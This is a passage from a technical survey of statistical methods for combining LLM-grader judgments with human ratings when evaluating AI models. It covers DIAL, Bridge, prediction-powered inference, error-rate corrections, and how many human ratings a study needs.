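| 2,000 | 0.00475 | 0.00075 | 0.004 | 4.5 points |
| 20,000 | 0.000475 | 0.000075 | 0.0004 | 1.4 points |

More human votes reduce both sampling errors but not the misfit, which comes from the directions. More grader labels wouldn't reduce the misfit either, because they would only locate the same directions more precisely. If the misfit is 0.01, using graders reduces the error up to 800 human votes and increases it after that. With 20,000 votes, the misfit would be more than 20 times as large as the total error from human votes alone.

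A finite λ avoids this problem because the human votes can then change the directions. The fit effectively uses between d and N − 1 directions, and more as λ falls. The formulas are approximations for large m, so the first row of the table is rough: 200 votes among 20 models is only about one vote per pair.

### Simulations with known answers

Cai and colleagues simulated ten models and four graders, with human scores that followed the shared direction exactly. They compared each estimated ranking with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With up to 200 human votes and 20,000 grader judgments, the two-stage version of DIAL cut the error to between an eighth and a fourteenth of that from human votes alone, and raised τ from 0.75 to 0.98. The formulas give a ninefold reduction in error. The adaptive version, which chooses λ by leave-one-out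 error, typically had at most 20% more error than the two-stage version.

In a second simulation, each grader had a fixed bias for each pair of models, which it repeated every time it judged that pair. With 800 human votes, the two-stage version was worse than human votes alone until there were more than 6,400 grader judgments. The adaptive version had a lower error than either at every number of grader judgments. Its τ was 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.89 for human votes alone.

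In a third simulation, people also cared about the direction on which the graders disagreed. The two-stage version had an error of about 0.04 when it used only the shared direction, regardless of how many human votes it had. When Cai and colleagues added the quirks, the adaptive versions and human votes alone were within 0.001 of each other, so the graders contributed almost nothing.

The order effect can also vary from pair to pair, but DIAL models it with a single number per grader. Strong variation more than doubled the adaptive version's error, from 0.0013 to 0.0027. That was still less than half the error of 0.0059 from human votes alone.

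### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

For the real-data experiments, Cai and colleagues collected 410,164 judgments from 18 open-weight and three commercial graders. They showed every pair of responses in both orders. The third benchmark, PandaLM, tests how well models follow instructions.

| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored items | 20 models | 6 models | 5 models |
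| Prompts with a human label | 7,738 | 1,199 | 945 |
| Human labels that picked a winner | 5,430 | 842 | 842 |
| Grader judgments | 321,668 | 49,172 | 39,324 |

All three benchmarks score whole models, so each experiment estimates between 5 and 20 scores. DIAL has no category for ties, and dropping ties and "both bad" votes removed 30% of the human labels on Arena. Cai and colleagues report that counting a tie as half a win for each model led to the same conclusions.

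The DIAL paper tested its order correction on the five graders whose verdicts changed most often when the responses swapped places, using 300 human votes on Arena, 80 on MT-Bench and 60 on PandaLM. The harder conditions kept only 5% of the swapped judgments, then added eight artificial graders that chose the first response 90% of the time. DIAL remained stable on all three benchmarks, while a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the grader votes without accounting for order became much worse. The correction helps less when graders see every pair in both orders, because averaging over the two orders then gives almost the same strengths as the correction, but on a compressed scale.

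Cai and colleagues compared DIAL's rankings with one based on held-out human votes. On Arena with all 21 graders, both versions of DIAL agreed well with that ranking even with few human votes. With so few votes, a fit to human votes alone often had no solution, since a model that loses every vote gets a strength of minus infinity. That fit existed in every random split of the data only with 800 or more human votes. None of the baselines included a mild penalty on extreme strengths, like Polyrating's, which would have given an answer with any number of votes, so the comparison makes human votes alone look weaker than they need to be.

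At budgets where human votes alone gave a ranking, the gains were modest. Another baseline, aggregate-then-calibrate (AtC), ranks the models by human votes and then adjusts the graders' shared scores to respect that ranking. It improved τ by 0.017 to 0.056 over human votes alone, which means it put two to five more of the 190 model pairs in the right order. AtC and adaptive DIAL differed by at most 0.013, or about one pair, so DIAL's gain at these budgets was at most about seven pairs. At the largest budget, 3,200 human votes, AtC was measurably better than DIAL.

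With only 2,000 grader judgments on Arena, adding human votes hardly improved the two-stage version but moved the adaptive version towards the ranking from human votes alone. With plentiful grader labels, the adaptive version had little advantage. It was much more stable than the two-stage version when Cai and colleagues added graders that reversed another grader's verdicts, though its results were erratic when there were many such graders. A panel of six small graders did nearly as well as all 21 on Arena and PandaLM, but not on MT-Bench. With that panel and the fewest human votes, the adaptive version was less stable than the two-stage one.

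Adding directions of disagreement to the shared direction barely improved the results on the real data, even when Cai and colleagues used the held-out votes to pick the best settings. The models ranged widely, from Dolly and StableLM to GPT-4, which makes a single strong factor more likely, as with the benchmark scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected.

The shared direction failed for one group of prompts, the 828 Arena prompts in languages other than English. Cai and colleagues test for misfit by comparing the loss of the two-stage fit with the loss of a fit to human votes alone. For 20 models and one direction, 2m times the difference should average 18 if the direction is adequate, and should exceed 28.9 only 5% of the time. On the non-English prompts, the test rejected the direction fitted to all prompts in every split where they could run it. A direction refitted to grader judgments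 on the non-English prompts alone passed every time and ranked the models better. The test needs many human votes in the category, because a fit to human votes alone existed in only 4% of splits with 100 votes and 38% of splits with 200.

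## Correcting grader scores without learned representations

The factor model and DIAL both learn hidden dimensions from many grader labels. The main alternatives instead use human ratings to correct a grader's score directly. Some predict how people would rate each output. Others estimate only an average, such as a model's win rate, which requires fewer assumptions.

### Bridge: a rescaled score plus measured features

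In August 2025, seven months before the factor model appeared, Maia Polo and other colleagues proposed a method called Bridge in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. It assumes that people have an underlying score for each output, and that a grader's underlying score is

grader score = b × human score + c(1) x(1) + c(2) x(2) + …

The x's are features the evaluator can measure, such as length or the amount of bold text. The number b allows for a different scale, and each c is how much more the grader rewards a feature than people do. A negative c means the grader undervalues the feature. As in the factor model, people and the grader have separate cutoffs.

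Suppose b is 2 and the c for length is −1. Two outputs both have a grader score of 1, but one is a standard deviation longer than average and the other is a standard deviation shorter. Solving the equation gives human scores of (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for the long output and (1 − 1)/2 = 0 for the short one. Correcting only the final score, as CORDIAL does, would give both outputs the same score.

Nobody observes either underlying score. Bridge gets around this with what its inventors call the logit trick:

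1. Find the probability that the grader gives each rating to each output. If the grader answers with a rating and nothing else, the evaluator can read this from its output probabilities. If it reasons first, the evaluator samples it many times and counts the ratings, because the probabilities after one piece of reasoning reflect that reasoning.
2. Find one score for each output, and one set of cutoffs for the grader, that reproduce those probabilities as closely as possible.
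3. Fit an ordered logit to the human ratings, with the grader's scores and the features as inputs. This gives b, the c's and the human cutoffs.

With only two categories, step 2 reduces to taking log-odds. A grader that approves an output 80% of the time gives it a score of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Adding a small constant to every probability keeps the scores finite when all the samples agree.

Without features, Bridge learns only b and a few cutoffs from human labels, four for ratings from 1 to 5 or two for votes with ties. This version was tested with 20 to 320 human labels on the 2,780 rated outputs of BigGen Bench and on 5,000 Arena comparisons. None of the BigGen Bench test prompts were used to fit it. Averaged over six graders, Bridge predicted human ratings better than the graders' raw probabilities did in accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy (the average loss per rating). Plain logistic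 regression on the raw probabilities did about as well on some measures, but Bridge was clearly better on BigGen Bench. Putting a few human-rated examples into the grader's instructions worked poorly.

### Do graders dislike long answers?

Bridge can also test where graders and people differ. Starting from 47 features, the evaluators merged those that were closely correlated, put the results on a common scale, and corrected for testing many features at once. These are some of the estimated c's, all statistically significant at the 5% level:

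| Grader | Length, BigGen Bench | Length, Arena | Creativity and engagement, Arena | Bold text, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.78 | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| Prometheus v2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |

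On this reading, all six graders undervalue length and creativity and overvalue bold text. The result for length contradicts earlier work by Dubois and colleagues, who assumed that graders favour long answers and adjusted a well-known leaderboard accordingly. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* attributes the difference to its focus on single outputs rather than whole models. It also suggests that graders share biases because their training is similar.

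Noise could also explain these results, because Bridge has no term for random error in the grader's score. Suppose a grader values length exactly as much as people do, so its true c is zero, but its scores are noisy. If people like long answers, they will still tend to prefer the longer ones among outputs with the same grader score, because length predicts some of the quality that the noisy score missed. Bridge would treat this as a grader bias against length. The table is consistent with this explanation. For every grader, the figure for length on Arena is 1.5 to 1.7 times the figure for creativity, as we would expect if each fit picked up the same human tastes and multiplied them by a different b.

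Which explanation is right matters for diagnosing a grader, but much less for predictions, which are just as good either way. Features improved predictions only a little on average. Most of the improvement came from the version without features, although for one grader on Arena, adding them changed some individual predictions a great deal. On technical Arena prompts, the differences between graders and people were not significant, but that subset was also smaller.

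Bridge can correct only for features that somebody has thought to measure. The factor model doesn't need a list of features because it infers its factors from disagreements among graders, but it needs many graders, while Bridge needs only one.

### Prediction-powered inference

Bridge's predictions are wrong if its equation is wrong. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this risk by asking for less. It estimates an average:

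estimate = average human rating + t × (average grader score on the unrated outputs − average grader score on the human-rated outputs).

The original version sets the tuning weight t to 1, so the estimate is the grader's average on the unrated outputs plus the average difference between human and grader scores on the rated ones. A later version, PPI++, chooses t from the data.

One model in the four-model example has 1,000 outputs, 100 of which have human ratings. The human ratings average 3.6. The grader's scores average 4.2 on those 100 outputs and 4.1 on the other 900. With t = 1, the estimate is 3.6 + (4.1 − 4.2) = 3.5. The grader's scores are 0.6 too high on average, but this error cancels in the subtraction. The remaining difference of 0.1 is evidence that the 100 rated outputs were slightly better than the rest. With t = 0.5 the estimate is 3.55, and with t = 0 it is the human average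 of 3.6.

If the evaluator picked the rated outputs at random, the two grader averages are equal in expectation, so the bracket is zero on average for any fixed t. A biased grader, or even one that scores at random, can therefore make the estimate noisier but not systematically too high or too low.

The outputs that people rate must be selected at random. Suppose the grader scores short outputs 0.2 too high and long ones 1.0 too high, and half the outputs are short. The average error is 0.6. If people rate only the short outputs because they take less time, the correction is 0.2 and the estimate for all the outputs is still 0.4 too high.

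The value of t determines how much the grader helps. The table assumes 100 human ratings, 900 other outputs, and a standard deviation of 1 point for both human and grader scores. Human ratings alone would give a margin of ±0.20.

| Correlation between grader and human scores | Margin with t = 1 | Best t | Margin with best t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ±0.26 | 0.18 | ±0.20 |
| 0.5 | ±0.21 | 0.45 | ±0.18 |
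| 0.8 | ±0.14 | 0.72 | ±0.13 |

With t = 1, two of these three graders make the estimate worse than it would be without them, but with the best t, none does. The evaluator has to estimate t from the same few human ratings, so a weak grader can still make the estimate slightly worse when the sample is small.

The guarantee covers averages over outputs that have been sampled for human rating, and a single prompt usually has no such sample. Subtracting 0.6 from the grader's score on every prompt would leave its ordering of the prompts unchanged. Categories fall between a single prompt and the full set. In a category with 20 prompts and two human ratings per model, human ratings alone gave a margin of ±1.4. A grader with a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings would reduce the margin to ±0.9 at best, and two ratings are far too few to estimate t.

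### Efficient estimates from a noisy grader

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared prediction-powered inference with methods that use the grader's error rates, such as the correction Lee and colleagues recommend. They also derived an efficient estimator, which has the smallest possible variance in large samples when the rated outputs are chosen at random.

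In an invented example with yes-or-no labels, two models answer 1,000 prompts, and people vote on 100 of them. The grader picks model A on 60 of those 100 prompts and on 500 of the other 900. People pick A on 42 of the 60 prompts where the grader picked A and on 10 of the 40 where it picked B, so A's human win rate on the 100 prompts is 52%.

The efficient estimator replaces each grader vote with the estimated probability that a human would choose A. Among the prompts with human ratings, humans chose A on 42 of the 60 where the grader chose A (0.70) and on 10 of the 40 where the grader chose B (0.25). The grader chose A on 560 of the 1,000 prompts, so A's estimated win rate is 0.56 × 0.70 + 0.44 × 0.25 = 50.2%.

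The error-rate correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, instead starts from the human choices and measures how often the grader matches them. The grader picked A on 42 of the 52 prompts where people picked A (81%), and B on 30 of the 48 where people picked B (62.5%). The method then uses these rates to solve for the human win rate that would produce the grader's 55.6% win rate on the unrated prompts.

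Each of these methods starts from the human win rate of 52% and adds some multiple of −4.4 points, which is the rate at which the grader chose A on the unrated prompts minus the rate on the rated ones.

| Method | Weight on the −4.4 points | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes alone | 0 | 52.0% |
| Efficient estimator, or PPI++ with the best t | 0.41 | 50.2% |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | 47.6% |
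| Rogan–Gladen | 2.31 | 41.7% |

The Rogan–Gladen weight here is 1/(0.81 + 0.625 − 1), or about 2.3. As the grader gets closer to guessing, this weight grows without limit, while the best weight shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the original prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ matches the efficient estimator in large samples. A maximum-likelihood fit that estimates the win rate and both error rates together also matches it.

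With ratings on a longer scale, a single weight may not be enough, because it treats a step from 1 to 2 the same as a step from 4 to 5. The efficient estimator instead fits either the average human rating for each grader rating or a smooth curve relating the two. In simulations with 2,000 outputs, this gave narrower confidence intervals than PPI++ when the relationship was curved and equally wide ones when it was straight.

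Simulations with yes-or-no labels used 2,000 outputs, 20 to 200 human labels and graders that were right 60% to 80% of the time. The efficient estimator and PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the original method's. With 60% accurate graders, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the efficient estimator and PPI++.

Chen and colleagues ran a test on real votes from three Arena match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and another model, with 414 to 494 votes each. They treated a random tenth of the votes as known, used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the grader, and repeated this 1,000 times.

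| Method | Average width of 90% intervals | Share containing the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | – | Between 0% and nearly 100% |
| Efficient estimator, PPI++, maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 | About 90% |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 0.35 to 0.44 | Slightly above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |

The test supports the ranking of the methods and gives strong reason not to use a grader alone, but it is not evidence that the graders reduced the number of human votes needed. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would alone give a 90% interval 0.24 to 0.26 wide for an even match, which is narrower than any interval in the table. These graders were weak. Adding the share of human votes for one side that a grader matched to the share it matched for the other side gives a total between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is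 perfect.

### Filtering out unhelpful grader labels

PPI++ applies one weight to every grader label, so a grader that is good on some prompts and bad on others can end up with a weight near zero. Suppose half the prompts ask for facts and half for jokes, and grader and human scores correlate at 0.6 on facts and −0.6 on jokes. If the grader's scores have the same average and spread on both kinds of prompt, and so do the human scores, the overall correlation is zero and PPI++ gives the grader's labels zero weight.

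*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) proposes filtered prediction-powered inference, which uses the grader's scores only where they help. In the example, it would drop the grader's scores on jokes and reduce the variance by up to 18%. The same filter applies to human-rated and unrated outputs, so the two parts of the correction still cancel on average, and the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed filter.

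Their rule keeps an output if people's expected rating and the grader's score are on the same side of their respective averages. The evaluator has to learn only whether the expected rating is above or below average, which takes fewer ratings than learning the expected rating itself. Xu and Sun prove that this filter beats PPI++ in large samples whenever the two are on the same side for some outputs and on opposite sides for others. The filter still discards information. In the example, giving jokes their own negative weight would double the reduction in variance to 36%.

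They tested the method on an archive of Arena votes. GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human votes over 39,716 comparisons without ties. They estimated the win rate of GPT-4-1106-Preview, which won 76% of its 5,360 comparisons. On these, GPT-5.2 agreed with people 72.05% of the time. A grader that always voted for GPT-4-1106-Preview would have agreed 76% of the time while providing no information. The correlation between GPT-5.2's votes and human votes was only 0.18, which limits the reduction in variance from PPI++ to about 3%.

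With 100 to 500 human votes and 1,000 or 2,000 grader votes, PPI++ was only marginally better than human votes alone, while the filtered version had a clearly lower error in every setting. The filter is a classifier that Xu and Sun trained to predict, from the text of the prompt and answers, whether GPT-5.2 would agree with the human voter. This differs from the rule in their proof. For example, suppose people choose GPT-4-1106-Preview in 65% of a certain kind of comparison, and GPT-5.2 chooses it too. The classifier would tend to keep these comparisons because GPT-5.2 and the voters usually agree, but the rule would drop them because 65% is below GPT-4-1106-Preview's average of 76%.

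The classifier also needs human votes for training, and 100 would be very few for a model that uses up to 2,500 word features or text embeddings. If an evaluator trains this filter on thousands of archived votes, those votes count towards the human ratings the method requires.

### Limits on the grader's error rates

Error-rate methods do badly when the evaluator has to estimate the rates from a few human labels, but they would work very well if the rates were known. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of the estimate when the rates are known. Suppose the grader's labels have a correlation of 0.5 with human labels, and for every human-labelled output there are nine with only a grader label. PPI++ reduces the variance by 23% compared with using human labels alone. Correcting with known error rates would reduce it by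 69%, and more grader labels would reduce it further.

Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, is meant to provide some of that benefit. It estimates three numbers together: the share of a model's outputs that are failures, the chance that the grader flags a real failure, and the chance that it flags an acceptable output. The evaluator restricts the last two to set ranges, by default 75% credible intervals from the human-labelled outputs.

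Say people label 50 outputs and find 10 failures. The grader flags 8 of the 10 failures and 4 of the 40 acceptable outputs. The ranges are then 60% to 88% for flagging a failure and 6.5% to 17.7% for a false alarm. If the grader flags 40% of another 1,950 outputs, here are the estimates under different limits:

| Limits on the grader's error rates | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 20% |
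| No limits | 30% |
| Within the 75% ranges | 31% |
| Fixed at exactly 80% and 10% | 42% |

Narrower limits make the estimate rely more on the measured error rates, which moves it further towards what the grader's labels imply. That reduces variance, but if the limits exclude the true rates, it adds a bias that more data won't remove. When failures are rare, errors in the assumed false-alarm rate matter most. At a failure rate of 5%, they shift the estimate 19 times as much as equal errors in the assumed chance of catching a failure.

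Shen and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often a small Qwen model misclassified toxic comments, with Llama 3.1 8B as the grader, and how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, with Llama 3.3 70B as the grader. Mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and the efficient estimator, so the typical error was up to about 5% lower. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

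A stratified version groups outputs by the grader's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group. It reduced mean squared error by up to 23% on the toxic comments and by more than 30% on the unsafe answers. Part of this gain may come from choosing better outputs for people to label, since the main experiments assigned more human labels to groups where the labels were more uncertain.

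The method's theory covers only error rates fixed in advance at exact values. The experiments instead use ranges that come from the same human labels used in the fit, and there is no proof that this works in general. The method also handles only two categories, so ratings from 1 to 5 would first have to be converted to pass or fail.

### Choosing between the families

An evaluator with four models, 1,000 prompts and 400 human ratings might want to know how good model A is on average and whether it beats model B on a particular prompt that no human has rated.

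| | Factor model | Bridge | PPI++ | Constrained error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Human score for each model on each prompt | Chance of each human rating for each output | Average human rating | Share of failures |
| Main assumption | People weigh the same factors that graders' labels reveal | Human score is a rescaled grader score, adjusted for measured features | People rate a random sample of the outputs | Random sample, and error rates within the limits |
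| With an uninformative grader | Human weights near zero | Similar predictions for all outputs, unless features help | Close to the human average | Close to the human average, if the limits are right |
| With a bias that the method can't represent | Wrong scores, possibly with narrow intervals | Wrong predictions | Still right on average | Still right on average, if the limits are right |
| Can it compare A and B on the unrated prompt? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

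PPI++ is hard to beat for estimating A's average. Its main assumption is about how the evaluator picked the outputs, which the evaluator controls and can document, while the other methods depend on assumptions about how people and graders arrive at their scores. That is a big advantage if a regulator or customer will rely on the number. Filtering is worth trying when the grader is much better on some kinds of prompts than others and there are enough human labels to find out which.

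Error-rate methods make the most sense for pass-or-fail questions when a larger, earlier study has measured the grader's error rates. If those rates stay the same, an evaluator can use them even when the failure rate has changed, whereas PPI++ needs a new random sample of human labels. But a grader that misses subtle failures will have a different error rate on a model whose failures are mostly subtle.

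Only the factor model and Bridge can make predictions for the unrated prompt. Bridge is the better choice with one grader and a few dozen human ratings, because it has to estimate only a few numbers from those ratings and can score a new output as soon as the grader has scored it. But it always makes the same prediction for two outputs with the same grader score and measured features. The strongest reason to accept the factor model's extra assumptions is that, with several graders that disagree in different ways, it can distinguish such outputs and learn that people agree with one grader on some prompts and another grader on others.

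An evaluator can combine these methods. Prediction-powered inference works with any prediction, so the factor model's or Bridge's predicted ratings can replace the raw grader scores in the formula. Chen and colleagues note that better-calibrated grader scores reduce the variance of all the estimators they study. The evaluator should use different human ratings for the fit and for the correction, as Li and colleagues do in their one-step correction. Good predictions then make the estimate of A's average more precise, and the estimate is still right on average even if the predictions are bad. The correction doesn't apply to the prediction for the single unrated prompt, which can still be wrong on average.

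## How many human ratings are needed, and from whom

The budget of 400 human ratings in the four-model example was arbitrary. Maia Polo and colleagues tested how the factor model's predictions depend on the number of human ratings. For each budget, they fitted the model to that many randomly selected human ratings and measured its average loss on the rest. They repeated this with 30 random splits of each dataset.

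| | Gecko | BigGen Bench | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated models | 4 image models | 4 language models | 10 language models |
| Prompts | About 1,000 | 695 | Nearly 5,000 |
| Human data | About 18,000 comparisons | 2,780 single-output ratings | Nearly 5,000 comparisons |
| A tenth of the human data | About 1,800 | 278 | About 500 |
| A tenth, per prompt | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The baselines use no graders. The simplest gives each model one strength for all prompts, as Bradley–Terry does. The "prompt-specific" baseline learns abilities and demands from human ratings alone, and Maia Polo and colleagues tried it with many different numbers of factors and penalty strengths. On Arena, they also used the version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard described earlier.

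Overall, the factor model had lower losses than the baselines on all three datasets, with or without fine-tuning. The prompt-specific baseline did well on Gecko once it had enough ratings, which Maia Polo and colleagues attribute to Gecko having several ratings per prompt. They don't say how many human ratings it would take to match the factor model using human ratings alone. The other two datasets have far fewer ratings per prompt and may not contain enough to do so.

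Cai and colleagues' formulas for DIAL suggest what each method loses to sampling error. When a statistical model is roughly right, each number fitted to m ratings adds about 1/(2m) to the expected loss. Here are the penalties with a tenth of the human ratings:

| | One strength per model | Factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Gecko, 1,800 votes | 5 numbers, penalty 0.001 | 12 numbers, penalty 0.003 |
| BigGen Bench, 278 ratings | 7 numbers, penalty 0.013 | 14 numbers, penalty 0.025 |
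| Arena, 500 votes | 11 numbers, penalty 0.011 | 12 numbers, penalty 0.012 |

On Arena, fitting the factor model adds barely more estimation error than fitting a single strength for each of the ten models, so almost any real information about prompts will make it the better predictor. On BigGen Bench, that information has to reduce the loss by at least 0.013 for the factor model to predict better. For scale, guessing evenly among five ratings gives a loss of 1.61. With only 50 ratings, the required reduction would be about 0.07, although the formula is rough for such small samples. Maia Polo and colleagues list a very small set of human ratings among the conditions that can harm the results.

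The experiment held out human ratings but not prompts or models, so it measures how well the factor model predicts missing human ratings for outputs that graders have already labelled. On Gecko, each pair of images also has about three votes, so at large budgets many held-out votes are on pairs for which the method already has another person's vote.

### What a grader is worth in human ratings

For a model's average score, there is a simple formula for how many human ratings a grader can save. Let r be the correlation between the grader's scores and human ratings, and σ² the variance of the human ratings. A straight-line prediction from the grader's score accounts for a share r² of that variance and leaves a remainder of 1 − r². If the evaluator has a practically unlimited supply of grader labels, the average of the predicted part is known, so only the remainder adds error. With m human ratings,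 the variance of the estimate is

(1 − r²)σ² / m.

An estimate that combines m human ratings with model-graded labels can be as precise as one based on m/(1 − r²) human ratings alone, where r is the correlation between the human ratings and the model's labels. PPI++ approaches this effective sample size in large samples.

The supply of grader labels is usually limited. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the version for a grader that has scored N outputs, m of which also have human ratings:

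effective sample size = m / (1 − r²(1 − m/N)).

In the four-model example, each model has 1,000 outputs and 100 human ratings.

| Correlation r | Gain with unlimited grader labels | Effective sample size, 100 of 1,000 rated | Margin on the model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | ±0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 129 | ±0.18 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 179 | ±0.15 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 369 | ±0.10 |

The gain rises steeply only when r is high, which is rare for individual preferences. If two models are evenly matched, there are no ties, and the grader picks each model half the time, r is twice the agreement rate minus 1. A grader that agrees with 80% of votes, roughly as often as people agreed with each other in Zheng and colleagues' study, therefore has an r of 0.6. Its gain is 1.56, so using it is equivalent to collecting about half as many votes again. To be equivalent to doubling the votes, a grader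 would have to agree with about 85% of them.

### Why a grader often can't double the data

When a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the grader's bias can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove this in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*.

An example with right and wrong answers shows where such a limit comes from. A model answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets 800 right. A grader answers the same questions, also with 80% accuracy, and marks the model's answer correct whenever it matches its own. With two options, every wrong answer from the grader produces a wrong verdict, so 200 verdicts are wrong.

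The evaluator benefits most if the grader catches all 200 of the model's errors and wrongly fails 200 correct answers. All 600 passes are then reliable, but half of the 400 fails are wrong, and only human labels can identify which ones. The variance left in that group is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, compared with 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the whole set, so the gain is 0.16/0.10 = 1.6.

If the grader and the model both have accuracy p, above 50%, the largest possible gain is 2p, which approaches 2 only as both become nearly perfect. The gain also depends on how the grader's errors are distributed. When both are 80% accurate, the maximum is 1.6, but the gain is only 1.36 if the grader is right equally often about the model's correct and wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues also found that the savings in their experiments were smaller than the theoretical limit.

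A more accurate grader can do much better. If it were 95% accurate and made all 50 of its errors on correct answers, the gain in the example would be 4. The limit therefore matters most for the newest models, because there may be no better model to grade them.

Human preferences have no correct answer, but the same arithmetic applies to votes if we replace the grader's accuracy with its agreement with the votes, and the model's accuracy with its win rate. In Xu and Sun's test, the win rate was 76% and the agreement was 72%, so the gain could not have exceeded 1.52. The actual gain was far lower because the grader's labels correlated only weakly with the votes.

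The limit applies to methods that have to be right on average whatever mistakes the grader makes. It doesn't apply to the factor model in the same way, because that model rules out most possible mistakes in advance by assuming that human preferences are a weighted sum of patterns in the graders' labels. If that assumption is true, votes on some prompts provide information about a prompt with no votes, where human data alone have an effective sample size of zero. If it is false, the estimates are more precise but centered on a wrong value.

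If the evaluator uses the factor model's predictions in prediction-powered inference, the gain for an average is again 1/(1 − r²), where r is now the correlation between those predictions and human ratings. That correlation could be higher than any single grader's because the predictions combine several graders and use human weights.

### Planning a study

Kim turns the effective sample size into a planning formula. The evaluator first decides how many human ratings a study without graders would need, n*. With N outputs scored by the grader, the number of human ratings required is

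m = (1 − r²) / (1/n* − r²/N).

Suppose n* is 200 and r² is 0.7:

| Outputs scored by the grader | Human ratings required |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 70 |
| 2,000 | 65 |
| Unlimited | 60 |

The number of human ratings needed never falls below n*(1 − r²), however many outputs the grader scores. Most of the reduction comes from the first grader scores, especially if the grader is poor. In Kim's examples for an n* of 100, increasing the grader scores from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 33 to 25 when r² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when r² is 0.1.

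The formula depends on r², which the evaluator has to estimate from earlier data or a pilot, and estimates from a small pilot are imprecise. If 30 pilot outputs give an r² of 0.7, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.85. With 2,000 grader scores, the required number of human ratings could then be from about 35 to 110. If the evaluator collects 65, the number required at an r² of 0.7, but the true r² is 0.47, the study will be about as precise as one with 120 human ratings alone, instead of 200. It is safer to plan with a value near the bottom of the interval, or to recalculate as ratings come in.

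### How small is too small?

Large-sample formulas can fail with only a few dozen human ratings. Arawjo's simulations examine how nine standard tests for differences between models or other conditions perform at that sample size, each with prediction-powered corrections for the grader's bias. The simulations form the basis of evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations. About 3.68 million trials had no real difference between conditions. When the simulated evaluator chose the outputs for human rating at random, the corrected tests reported a difference in close to the intended 5% of these trials.

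Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each condition, and evalstats doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15. Arawjo says the simulations only loosely informed the minimum of 15. If each evaluated model is a condition, four models need 120 ratings, so the budget of 400 is enough for overall scores. It isn't enough to score the models on a category of 20 prompts, which would get about two ratings per model.

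In the simulations, a grader with an r² of 0.4 typically increases the effective sample size by about 50%. At 0.2, the gain can be as low as 6%, and Arawjo advises against using a grader with an r² below 0.2. For yes-or-no labels, an r² of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and an r² of 0.2 to a kappa of about 0.43.

The correction is still needed when the grader agrees closely with human raters. For ratings from 1 to 5, Arawjo found that tests on uncorrected grader scores were most likely to produce a false difference when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no labels, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a grader with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false differences about 37% of the time.

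A grader's scores can correlate very well with human ratings and still show a false difference between models. Suppose two models are equally good, but the grader scores one of them 0.2 too high. With 1,000 outputs per model and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is 0.045, so the false gap is more than four standard errors. The correlation can stay high because it mostly reflects the difference between good and bad outputs. A noisier grader would agree less with human ratings, but its margin of error would also be wider, so a small bias would be less likely to produce a statistically significant gap.

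Arawjo gives an example with simulated scores. A developer adds style rules to make an AI model's written feedback plainer, and a grader scores 60 pieces of feedback from each version, each out of 25. The grader gives longer feedback higher scores, and the new version's feedback is shorter. By the grader's scores alone, the new version is 0.08 points worse (95% interval −1.15 to 0.98). After correction with 15 human ratings per version, it is 1.43 points better (0.53 to 2.32), and the true difference is 1.5 points in its favour. The grader would have passed a routine check, because its agreement with the human ratings was 0.83.

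Perfect agreement in a small sample is also a problem, because the sample then contains no grader errors from which to estimate the correction. A grader that matches all 30 human ratings could still be wrong on up to about 10% of outputs. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition to the rated sample, one that the grader scores slightly too high and one that it scores slightly too low. The margin of error then allows for some disagreement, while the estimated bias stays at zero.

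For comparisons between models, people should rate the models' outputs on the same prompts. In the four-model example, they would rate all four outputs on each of 100 prompts, instead of 400 outputs picked separately. If half the variance in ratings comes from prompt difficulty, that half cancels when one model's rating is subtracted from another's, and the margin of error on the gap between two models falls from ±0.28 to ±0.20. However, people would see only 100 different prompts instead of about 340, which could reduce the variety of prompt demands available to the factor model.

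### Choosing which outputs people rate

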